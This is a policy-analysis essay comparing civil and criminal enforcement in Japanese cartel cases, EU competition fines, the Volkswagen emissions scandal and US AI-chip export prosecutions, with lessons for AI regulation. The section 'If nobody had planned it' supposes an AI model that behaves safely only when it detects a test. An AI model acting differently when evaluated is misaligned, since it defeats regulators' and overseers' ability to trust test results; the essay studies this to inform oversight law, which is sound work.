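The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) usually begins with an administrative investigation, which can end in an order to stop the violation and a financial penalty called a surcharge. Under Article 47 of the Antimonopoly Act, its inspectors may enter business offices, order people to hand over documents and summon them for questioning. They cannot force their way in, so they rely on the penalties for refusing. The OECD's *Case Prioritisation and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), which reproduces a note by Japan, calls this "indirect enforcement". An individual who refuses an inspection risks up to a year in prison or a fine of ¥3 million, and since a reform passed in 2019 the company risks a fine of up to ¥200 million. Japan uses criminal law to support civil inspections, whereas the European Commission relies on its own fines.

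In a criminal investigation, JFTC staff obtain a warrant from a judge in Tokyo and can then search premises and seize evidence by force. The JFTC has had this power only since January 2006.

When inspectors from the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) arrive, a company can tell whether the investigation is administrative or criminal. In an administrative case, they must hand over a notice stating the case's title, the main suspected facts and the provisions involved, according to the JFTC's *Template pursuant to Section 3(a) of the ICN Framework* (2026). In a criminal case, they must show the warrant. The executives of FLIR Systems, by contrast, had to guess whether American prosecutors were working with the SEC. For administrative investigations, the JFTC also has a procedure for returning confidential correspondence with outside lawyers unread, if the company has stored it properly and the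 suspected breach is of a kind eligible for leniency. It adopted the procedure partly so that companies could take advice before deciding whether to cooperate.

The law tries to stop the Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) from using its easier powers to build criminal cases. The Antimonopoly Act provides that the powers in Article 47 "must not be construed as being granted for conducting criminal investigation", according to the text on Japanese Law Translation, a government website. The JFTC's *Rules on Investigation of Criminal Cases by the Fair Trade Commission* (2005) separate the two kinds of investigation. Only staff of the criminal investigation department can act as criminal investigators. An administrative inspector who finds signs of a crime may not tell them directly. The inspector reports to the head of the Investigation Bureau, who reports to the JFTC's commissioners, and they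 decide whether to open a criminal investigation.

This stops an inspector from informally passing information to the criminal team, but the information can still reach that team through his superiors. The Investigation Bureau includes both groups, so its head knows what each is doing. In a 2004 tax case, Japan's Supreme Court also read a similar restriction narrowly. It held that auditors may not use their powers as a means of criminal investigation, but do not break this rule merely because they can foresee that criminal investigators may later use the evidence.

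Some EU countries punish certain cartel conduct with prison, as Germany does with bid rigging. The European Commission can share evidence with these countries' competition authorities, but Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 bars them from using it to send anyone to prison, because the Commission has no comparable sanctions. A regulator that shares test results with foreign AI authorities could accept a similar condition, which might make employees more willing to speak to it.

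### Who decides to prosecute

Japanese prosecutors cannot bring charges for cartels and similar offences unless the JFTC files an accusation with the Prosecutor General, whereas American prosecutors do not need the SEC's permission to bring charges. Japan's requirement is justified by the JFTC's expertise in markets and corporate behaviour. The Prosecutor General can ask the JFTC to investigate a suspected crime, and prosecutors and the JFTC meet to discuss cases before an accusation is filed. If the Prosecutor General decides not to prosecute after an accusation, he must explain why to the Prime Minister.

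The JFTC must by statute file an accusation if a criminal investigation convinces it that a crime took place, but it keeps its discretion by choosing which investigations to run as criminal ones. Under a 2005 policy, last revised in 2020, it seeks criminal penalties for "vicious and serious" violations with a wide effect on people's lives, such as price-fixing cartels. It also seeks them for violations by repeat offenders, or by companies that ignore its orders, where administrative measures would not be enough.

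The Japanese criteria focus on harm and repetition, while the American screening policy described earlier focuses on falsified data and concealment. If AI regulators used the Japanese criteria, a developer that concealed one failed test and harmed nobody would probably face only civil enforcement, even if its manager had acted deliberately.

The JFTC rarely refers cases to prosecutors. It has filed accusations in 11 cases since it gained search powers in 2006, about one every two years, and it filed none between the end of 2008 and the middle of 2012. Jiji Press' *Japan FTC Accuses 5 Oil Distributors of Cartel* reports that the latest accusation, in April 2026, was the first since February 2023.

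The JFTC uses milder measures much more often. Under a separate law that protects small suppliers from larger customers, it recommends corrective action and, as a rule, publishes the company's name. It made 4 recommendations in the 2021 fiscal year and 39 in 2025. A company that does not comply may face an order or a surcharge under the Antimonopoly Act. This is close to the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The rise in recommendations does not show whether companies are treating suppliers better or the JFTC is looking harder.

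### From Olympic contracts to diesel and beer

The most recent criminal case to produce verdicts involved the Tokyo Olympics. In November 2022 prosecutors and the JFTC searched the advertising company Dentsu and others suspected of sharing out contracts to plan and run Olympic events. Prosecutors arrested four people in early February 2023, but could not charge anyone until the JFTC filed an accusation. The JFTC accused six companies and seven individuals on 28 February, and prosecutors filed charges the same day.

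The Tokyo District Court fined Dentsu Group ¥300 million in January 2025, and the Supreme Court has since made the fine final. The last of the six companies to receive a verdict, the events firm Same Two, denied taking part. In September 2026 the court fined it ¥150 million and gave its former president 18 months in prison, suspended for three years, as reported in Jiji Press' *イベント会社に罰金１．５億円＝五輪談合、６社すべて有罪*. The judge inferred from a meeting at which Dentsu's side asked the firm to bid for swimming and other events that the former president knew his firm was more likely to win work if it followed the wishes of Dentsu and the organising committee. All six companies have now been convicted at first instance, although others are appealing.

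The JFTC's next criminal case was against sellers of diesel fuel. It searched their offices in September 2025 and accused five companies the following April. All five admitted the cartel when their trial opened in September 2026, according to Jiji Press' *5 Japanese Oil Distributors Admit Price Cartel in Trial*. Prosecutors told the court that regional meetings about prices went back to at least 2012, but the charges cover only agreements made between October and December 2024, which left them much less to prove.

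The diesel case also shows how an inspection can lead companies to hide their agreements. In February 2025 the JFTC inspected businesses in Nagano, a region northwest of Tokyo. According to Jiji Press' *石油販売５社、カルテル認める＝法人向け軽油「業界で１２年から」*, prosecutors said the diesel sellers then stopped meeting in private restaurant rooms and made their agreements by phone. Staff told investigators that the practice was so normal in the industry that they had grown numb to it.

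On 7 October 2026 the JFTC used a warrant again, at Japan's four largest brewers, which it suspects of coordinating beer price rises. An unnamed source said in Japan Today's *Japan watchdog probes 4 major brewers over alleged beer price cartel* that sales representatives had secretly discussed prices after their trade association's monthly meetings. The brewers confirmed the investigation and promised to cooperate. The JFTC has not yet accused them of a crime.

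### The first company to confess

Both authorities rely on cartel members to report each other. The first company to confess can escape the fine, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. This leniency raises the chance of detection in the deterrence condition without adding inspectors. In 2016, the European Commission fined Europe's largest truck makers but spared MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

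In Japan, the first company to confess before the JFTC starts investigating pays no surcharge. The second gets 20% off, and up to another 40% for cooperating. The JFTC also has a policy of not seeking criminal charges against the first company or its officers and employees who cooperate, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). In the diesel case, a sixth company, Taiyo Koyu, confessed and avoided prosecution, The Nation's *Japan files criminal case against five oil firms over diesel price-fixing* (2026) reports.

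Protecting the employees matters because they know what happened at the meetings. If only the company were protected, its managers would have good reason to stay silent or resist its confession. The JFTC can credibly promise this protection because it controls accusations. An American regulator could promise that prosecutors would not bring charges only if the prosecutors agreed.

Leniency would work less well for the missing safety test because the developer acted alone. No rival can confess first, so the company can wait to see whether anyone notices. An AI law could instead protect the first person inside the company who reports the deletion, so that the manager would have to worry that a colleague might report it first. Japanese-style leniency would work better if several developers had secretly agreed to skip the same test.

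### Speed, fault and personal responsibility

Under the EU's design, officials need no warrant to search offices and do not have to prove a guilty mind. Supporters can argue that this makes it faster than criminal law. Searches certainly take less preparation, but it is less clear whether penalties come sooner.

| Case | Track | Search or inspection | First penalty for the company | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
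| E.ON, broken seal | EU civil | May 2006 | January 2008 | 20 months |
| IFF, deleted messages | EU civil | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months |
| Truck makers' cartel | EU civil | January 2011 | July 2016 | 5½ years |
| Dentsu Group, Olympic contracts | Japanese criminal | November 2022 | January 2025 | 26 months |
| Same Two, Olympic contracts | Japanese criminal | November 2022 | September 2026 | 3 years 10 months |
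| Diesel sellers | Japanese criminal | September 2025 | None by early October 2026 | More than a year |

Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ greatly in size. The truck cartel lasted 14 years and covered most of Europe. Still, both EU cases took more than a year, even though obstruction was easy to prove.

EU competition fines require fault, but under Article 23 negligence is enough. In a 2013 case about Austrian freight companies, the Court of Justice held that a company can be fined if it could not have been unaware that its conduct restricted competition, even if its lawyers had told it that the conduct was legal. By contrast, an American taxpayer who sincerely misunderstands his duty can have a defence under *Cheek*. Under the EU approach, a developer could probably still be fined if its lawyers had wrongly advised that it did not have to report a failed test.

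The Commission fines companies rather than individuals, so the employee who deleted messages at IFF owed no fine. Coffee's argument for personal liability applies too. IFF could dismiss or sue an employee who deletes messages, but a company that benefits from the deletion may prefer not to.

Individuals in Japan can be imprisoned for up to five years for a cartel offence, but courts generally suspend the sentences. In the diesel case the JFTC accused no individuals, apparently because the cartel had gone on for so many years. It may have seemed unfair to punish the latest managers for a practice they had inherited. Criminal enforcement therefore doesn't guarantee that individuals will be punished, though having to defend oneself in court for three years may itself be a punishment. Japanese law also allows a surcharge on a company on top of a criminal fine, but deducts half of the fine from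 the surcharge. EU law also limits double punishment.

### Are the EU's fines really criminal?

Companies have long objected to the EU's labelling its competition fines as non-criminal. Öberg observes in *The definition of criminal sanctions in the EU* that commentators and courts generally call a sanction criminal if it is severe and meant to punish, rather than simply to deter or compensate. A fine of up to 10% of turnover, set according to the gravity of the breach, seems to fit that description. Critics argue that if the fines are criminal, they should be imposed by an independent court rather than by the Commission, which investigates the company, brings the case and decides the outcome.

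The European Court of Human Rights, a non-EU court that enforces the European Convention on Human Rights, has accepted the first half of this argument. To decide whether a penalty is criminal, it considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the label in national law. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), it treated a €6 million fine from Italy's competition authority as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. But it found no violation, because Menarini could appeal to courts that could examine the facts and change the fine. In an earlier case about a Finnish tax penalty, it had placed competition fines outside the "hard core" of criminal law, so the usual protections need not apply to them in full.

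The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2013. The Commission had fined Schindler, a lift maker, about €144 million over a cartel, and Schindler argued that only a court should be able to impose such a penalty. The court rejected this argument. It considered companies sufficiently protected because EU judges can review both the law and the facts, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

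That answer depends on judges using those powers. One judge dissented in *Menarini* because he thought the Italian courts had not truly re-examined the authority's decision. The risk of weak review would be greater with AI, where a court may be tempted to accept a regulator's opinion on whether a test was adequate. Judges would need independent technical advice to disagree with that opinion. A US agency that copied the EU's fines would also face the jury-trial limits in *Jarkesy* and *FCC v. AT&T*.

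## Volkswagen and the deceived emissions regulators

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States that met pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Software in the cars detected when they were being tested and changed how they ran. This makes the case the closest precedent for an AI model that is safe only when tested, closer than cartels, whose members hide records from inspectors. Regulators used civil powers to get the company to admit the deception. Prosecutors in two countries then tried to prove who had planned it, and the German prosecutions are continuing.

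### How the cars recognised a test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car model in the United States, and separate approval from the California Air Resources Board to sell it there. It must submit test results with its application. The tests use a dynamometer, a set of rollers that let a car drive in place, and follow a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers could therefore program the cars to recognise the sequence.

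Volkswagen admitted in the *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* it signed with the US Department of Justice in January 2017 that the software ran the emission controls at full strength only when it detected a test. At other times it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. Managers had realised by 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that met the new American limit and also attracted enough buyers. In Audi's larger engines, the software reduced the use of a urea solution that cleans the exhaust, because using enough of it would have required a bigger tank and left less room for luggage.

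Some engineers objected from the start. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that a function borrowed from Audi was pure test-cheating and could "absolutely not be used" in the American cars. That November a senior manager decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior managers, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate the problem. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen also installed this version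 in cars it had already sold, telling customers and regulators that the software update was an improvement.

### The road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in ordinary driving. The award was about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, city streets and mountain roads in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

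| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the limit | Result on the dynamometer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, less than half the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not selected for this test |

The road tests began with warm engines. Cars normally pollute most just after a cold start, so cars A and B should have been cleaner on the road than in the laboratory. Car C showed that a diesel car could stay within the limit in most kinds of driving.

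Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They didn't name the manufacturers, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. They also suggested that car A's exhaust filter caused part of its excess emissions by disrupting other equipment while cleaning itself. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. Measurements like these can prove that a product behaves differently under test, but the regulators had to question the company to find out why.

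### Why Volkswagen confessed

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. A month later, an internal task force told a senior manager what the company might have to pay per car if regulators discovered the software. Managers decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years, and the threat of a large penalty gave its managers a reason to keep lying.

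California and the EPA asked increasingly detailed questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In December the company started a voluntary recall that was supposed to solve the problem. California tested the recalled cars and found only a limited benefit, as the EPA later explained in its notice of violation.

The regulators' strongest tool was their power to withhold approval of new models, but it failed the first time they used it. In January 2015 California refused to approve Audi's larger 2016 diesels until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem as the smaller cars. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day. The regulator had road measurements of the smaller cars but apparently none of the larger ones, so it had to rely on Audi's word.

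The regulators then threatened not to certify the smaller 2016 diesels. Volkswagen managers in Germany asked for a briefing and got it on 27 July. On 18 August they approved a script for a meeting with California officials the next day. The script still concealed the software and was meant to get the 2016 cars approved. At the meeting an employee ignored the script and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA published its notice of violation on 18 September.

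The threat to withhold approval is the best explanation for the confession, because Volkswagen could not have sold any 2016 diesels without that approval. But the managers responded to the threat by planning another lie. California's retests had already ruled out the company's excuses, and one employee was unwilling to repeat them. No one can know how long the managers would have kept lying if that employee had gone along with the plan. The Justice Department did not count the confession as voluntary.

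Volkswagen's confession was also incomplete. On 2 November the EPA accused it of cheating with its larger engines too, which emitted up to nine times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen denied the accusation the same day. Audi admitted part of it under questioning on 19 November, and admitted more the following year.

Unlike a fine, withholding approval costs the company money immediately, and the regulator needs only an unexplained result, not proof of who caused it. For the imagined AI developer, a delay would cancel the gain from leaving out the failed test. But a regulator can only withhold approval if the law requires approval before release. Withholding it can also hurt an honest company that cannot explain an odd measurement, and doesn't affect products that customers already own.

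### Buybacks and repairs

For the cars already on the road, regulators used other civil powers. In January 2016 California rejected Volkswagen's plan to repair the smaller diesels, and the EPA agreed that the plan was inadequate (EPA, *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). A settlement later that year let owners sell their cars back to Volkswagen, or keep them and have them repaired if regulators approved a repair. Volkswagen also paid into a fund to reduce nitrogen oxides elsewhere.

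| Payment in the United States | Track | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with environmental authorities and car owners | Civil | $15 billion |
| Additional civil penalties | Civil | $1.5 billion |
| Criminal fine | Criminal | $2.8 billion |

The $15 billion figure comes from Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017), which also noted that Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt before buying back its cars.

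The civil settlement also reduced the criminal fine. The Justice Department started with an estimated loss of $8.5 billion, which it had already halved to allow for the risk of losing in court. The federal sentencing guidelines multiply the loss by a factor that depends on the company's guilt, in this case between 2 and 4, so the fine could have been from $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. The department took about 20% off the lower figure because Volkswagen had cooperated, bringing it to $13.7 billion. It then subtracted $11 billion, its estimate of the present value of the payments to owners and the pollution fund, which left roughly the $2.8 billion that Volkswagen paid.

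About four-fifths of the discounted criminal penalty went to owners and environmental projects instead of the Treasury. That seems sensible, since a company that pays for the damage should not have to pay the same amount again as a fine. The arrangement also gave Volkswagen a reason to settle the civil claims before sentencing.

### The guilty plea and the deleted files

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes: conspiring to defraud the United States and Volkswagen's customers and to violate the Clean Air Act, obstructing justice, and importing cars using false statements. The company accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor, who also oversaw promises it had made in a civil settlement.

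The obstruction charge concerned events in the last days before the confession. In late August 2015 Volkswagen's American subsidiary drafted an order telling staff to preserve documents about emissions. A company lawyer in Germany told engineers that the order was imminent and suggested they check what documents they had. Several took this as advice to delete them. The order reached the German staff on 1 September. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked a contractor to do the same. One senior manager obtained a hard drive containing managers' emails and later asked his assistant to throw it away.

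Volkswagen recovered many of the files, but the deletions still added three points to the score that determines the multiplier. Without those points, the guidelines would have set the lower multiplier at 1.6 instead of 2, and the bottom of the range would have been $3.4 billion lower. That difference is larger than the entire fine, and far larger than the €15.9 million that International Flavors & Fragrances paid in the EU for deleted messages.

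Obstruction is a separate offence from the breach under investigation. A manager who destroys a test log to keep it from a federal investigation can go to prison even if the testing rule itself carries only a civil penalty. Prosecutors must prove that he acted knowingly and corruptly, but that is often easier than proving what he thought of the test, because someone who deletes files the day before he has to preserve them is unlikely to have done it by mistake.

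American prosecutors had less success reaching the people responsible. When they charged six executives in January 2017, they believed five were in Germany, according to the Oman Observer's *VW pleads guilty, pays $4.3bn in US dieselgate*. The German constitution generally bars the extradition of citizens to countries outside the EU. The sixth, Oliver Schmidt, had been arrested in Miami and was sentenced to seven years. James Liang, an engineer who helped design the software and cooperated with prosecutors, got 40 months. Prosecutors also charged IAV, a German engineering company, for helping to build the software.

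### Searching the company's lawyers

In September 2015 Volkswagen hired the law firm Jones Day to investigate the scandal internally and represent it before the American authorities. According to Dispute Resolution Germany, the firm interviewed more than 700 employees. Volkswagen never published the findings. Jones Day's files would have given an outside investigator the best available account of who knew what.

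In March 2017 Munich prosecutors raided Audi's headquarters three hours before its annual press conference, according to BloombergQuint's *VW Loses Legal Bid to Keep Diesel Scandal Report Under Wraps* (2018). On 15 March they searched Jones Day's Munich office and took paper files and a large amount of data about Audi's engines. Volkswagen, Jones Day and three of the firm's lawyers went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which stopped the prosecutors from using the material until it had ruled.

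The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for the prosecutors in *Constitutional complaints relating to the search of a law firm* (2018). It accepted the lower courts' view that German law protects a lawyer's files from seizure only if the client is a suspect in the same investigation, or is in a similar position. Volkswagen was Jones Day's client, but the Munich investigation was about Audi, which had not hired the firm. Prosecutors in Braunschweig were investigating Volkswagen's own engines, but the court treated that as a separate case. It also held that a company does not gain protection merely because it fears a future investigation and hires a lawyer. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could move incriminating evidence to their lawyers' offices.

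A lower court had ruled that the prosecutors could not seize data from servers in Belgium without a formal request for legal assistance, according to White & Case's *Federal Constitutional Court draws formal limits*. In November 2024 the European Court of Human Rights rejected complaints by Jones Day and its lawyers, partly because the search had excluded documents about Volkswagen itself, as the law firm Noerr's *No ban on seizing documents from internal investigations* explains. The Braunschweig prosecutors could not use the seized files.

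The ruling helps prosecutors in the short run, but it may discourage companies from investigating themselves thoroughly or employees from speaking openly to company lawyers. Companies can also easily avoid its effects. Pohlmann & Company's *ECHR confirms Federal Constitutional Court in Jones Day case* advises corporate groups to consider having each company involved sign its own contract with the lawyers. An AI developer that took this advice before investigating a failed safety test would have a better chance of keeping the results from German prosecutors.

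### The German convictions

The first German criminal verdict was against Audi's former chief executive, Rupert Stadler, and two others. Stadler received a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and had to pay €1.1 million, which is now final. In May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Pravda's *Emisný škandál Dieselgate* gives their sentences:

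| Defendant's former role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Senior manager in diesel engine development | 4 years 6 months in prison |
| Head of drive technology | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| Head of emissions control | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

The most senior of the four convicted managers received the shortest sentence. The managers consider themselves scapegoats and have appealed, according to AWP's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. The case against Martin Winterkorn, chief executive when the scandal broke, is on hold because he is too ill to stand trial. He denies any criminal responsibility.

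More trials are under way. *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (dpa-AFX) reports that the latest, with six defendants, has more than 150 hearings planned until December 2028, although prosecutors filed the charges in 2021. More than 30 people are also under investigation for false testimony in the Braunschweig proceedings.

Civil enforcement was much faster. Regulators had an admission within 18 months of the first road results and a settlement for owners less than a year later. But they did not need to find out who had approved the software in 2006, and they could not have imprisoned anyone for it. The criminal cases produced the convictions, the Jones Day files and a detailed public account of the fraud. Much of the American evidence came from Volkswagen, which interviewed hundreds of witnesses and recovered deleted files. It had far more reason to do that work because it faced a criminal fine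 of at least $17 billion.

### If nobody had planned it

Volkswagen's managers intended to deceive the regulators. Suppose instead that an AI model learned during training to refuse dangerous requests only when they looked like a test, and that nobody at the developer intended or noticed this.

Most of the criminal case would fail. A conspiracy requires at least two people who agree to break the law, and Volkswagen's false statements were crimes because its employees knew they were false. There would be no plan for an employee to reveal at a meeting, and investigators searching the developer's offices would find no email like the one from May 2006.

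Civil enforcement would work better than criminal enforcement in the AI case. The university researchers only had to measure exhaust gases, and California could withhold approval without knowing the cause of the discrepancy. But withholding approval from the AI developer would produce an answer more slowly. Volkswagen could explain the discrepancy as soon as someone chose to tell the truth, while the AI developer would first have to discover why its model behaved differently, which might take months of research and might not succeed. Repairs would also be harder without the knowledge that Volkswagen's engineers had from writing their own software.

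The American rule against "defeat devices", as regulators call such software, is a useful model for an AI law. It covers any element of a car's design that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls, if this makes them less effective in normal driving. It has exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage. Regulators do not have to prove that anyone meant to cheat. However, the element must sense these conditions "for the purpose of" adjusting the controls, and an AI developer could argue that behaviour nobody designed has no purpose. The rule also requires manufacturers to list and justify each such element, which a developer could not do for behaviour it did not know about. An AI statute could avoid both problems by prohibiting any significant difference between a model's behaviour under test and in use, whatever the cause.

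Criminal law would become relevant again once somebody noticed the difference. Some of the Volkswagen managers who hid the software had no part in creating it. One joined the company in 2011, learned about the software the following year and helped conceal it. Similarly, if the developer's employees saw that the model gave dangerous answers to real users and still told the regulator that it was safe, they would be lying, even though the behaviour was an accident.

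A company that wants to avoid this risk may decide not to check whether its models behave differently in use than in tests. Lawmakers could respond by requiring developers to make that comparison and report any gap. The EPA took a step in this direction a week after its first notice of violation, when it announced that it would screen for defeat devices in future compliance checks. Independent checks would be harder for AI. The university researchers could measure a car's exhaust on any public road, but developers hold most of the records of how people use their AI models.

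## Export controls on AI chips

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China and many other countries, and it can punish unlicensed exports with civil penalties, criminal penalties or both. These controls protect national security and don't require anyone to test a model or report the result, but they show how civil and criminal enforcement already work on the companies that supply the AI industry.

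The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and investigates breaches. The Justice Department prosecutes.

### One set of rules, two sets of penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it unlawful to break any export rule, order or licence. Its civil and criminal penalties cover the same unlawful acts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose civil penalties for most of them without proving fault. To secure a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully, which courts generally take to mean that they knew their conduct was illegal.

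| | Civil track | Criminal track |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine per violation | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million |
| Prison | None | Up to 20 years |
| Other consequences | Loss of licences, ban on exporting | Forfeiture of goods and proceeds, ban on exporting for up to 10 years |

The statute set the fixed civil sum at $300,000, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* gives the current figure. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that this figure did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office cancelled that year's adjustment.

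The maximum civil fine exceeds the Act's maximum criminal fine for any shipment worth more than $500,000. For a $10 million shipment, BIS could impose a civil fine of $20 million, while the Act limits the criminal fine to $1 million. Prosecutors can seek more than that under a general federal statute that allows fines of twice the offender's gain. They can also seek forfeiture of the gross proceeds. A smuggler who bought chips for $9 million and sold them for $10 million would forfeit the full $10 million, although he made only $1 million.

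Tying the civil penalty to the transaction keeps it in proportion to the gain. An AI safety law could not copy this directly, because a missing test result has no sale price. It would need another measure, such as the money the developer saved by avoiding a delay.

The Act's rule on false statements would be easier to copy. It prohibits misleading BIS or concealing a material fact. It also treats every statement as continuing in effect, so a company that learns that something it told BIS has changed must correct it in writing immediately. Under such a rule, an AI developer that truthfully reported a model as safe would commit a breach if it later found the model giving dangerous answers and didn't report it.

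### From a licence to a prosecution

Enforcement starts with the licence application, in which the exporter states who will receive the chips and how they will be used. BIS widened the licence requirement in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

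After the chips arrive, BIS can carry out an end-use check, in which an officer visits the buyer to see whether the chips are where the exporter said they would be. If something looks wrong, BIS can demand the exporter's records or issue a subpoena.

A company that finds its own breach can make a voluntary self-disclosure. In serious cases, this halves the maximum starting figure under BIS's penalty guidelines, from $20 million to $10 million for the $10 million shipment. BIS may close a minor case with a warning letter. In a more serious case, it sends a charging letter, and the company can settle or ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court stopped the SEC from using this kind of in-house hearing for fraud penalties. The government could argue that foreign trade is different, but the Court has not decided the point.

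BIS can refer the case to the Justice Department at any stage. Its own agents can carry firearms, execute search warrants, make arrests and set up companies for undercover work, so BIS, unlike an IRS auditor, doesn't need to hand the file to a separate criminal branch. The limits on using civil powers for a criminal case come from court decisions such as *Kordel* and *Stringer*, because the Act has no firewall like Japan's and no cut-off like the one for tax summonses.

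Agents can detain and seize chips that they believe someone is about to export illegally. If a court convicts the smuggler, the government keeps the chips. BIS can also stop exports before anyone has proved a breach. If a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order, which bars a company from exporting. It can also add a company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exports to that company then require a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

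### Cadence

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university was using American components in supercomputers thought to simulate nuclear explosions. Cadence kept selling to the university under the name Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department, the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. The sales came to about $45 million over roughly five years.

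The Cadence case began as a civil matter, with a BIS subpoena in February 2021, and became a criminal one as well when the Justice Department sent its own subpoena in November 2023. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and settled with both authorities on the same day. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalty was more than $95 million, but each authority credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the company paid about $140 million in total.

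That is roughly three times the value of the sales. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty of that size would deter a company that kept the entire sale price as profit only if the chance of detection were above about one in three. Cadence's profit was smaller than the sale price, so a lower chance of detection would have been enough. The resolution came four and a half years after the first subpoena. It included no charges against individuals, even though an identifiable manager sent the email about the university's name.

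### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Texas into a network that smuggled Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using falsified shipping papers that hid what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million of the funding came from China.

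Prosecutors charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. They alleged that Gong's group bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or countries such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the group declared the chips as ordinary computer parts.

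The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. That is less than a third of the $160 million in Hsu's case alone, but a conviction would not have recovered any chips that had already reached China. An AI regulator could rarely make a similar seizure, since it can't intercept a copy of a model at a port.

### The Supermicro servers

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers, the computers that hold the chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a sales manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

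The $2.5 billion that press reports often give for the diversion is the value of all the servers the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The indictment says that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, and the total diverted is unknown.

When the Commerce Department came to inspect the servers, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and moving the stickers to the dummies. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the staging to December 2025 and reports that, according to the indictment, Sun lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

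Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to three conspiracy charges and obstruction of justice. A judge will sentence him in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw denies the charges and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said after an independent review that its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme.

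### Why prosecutors can prove these cases

Chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Buying them, packing them, declaring them to customs and paying for freight each leave a record in a different company's files. Investigators can compare those records without anyone's cooperation. If an exporter declared 500 servers for Malaysia and the warehouse there holds 500 dummies, investigators don't need an expert to see that something is wrong.

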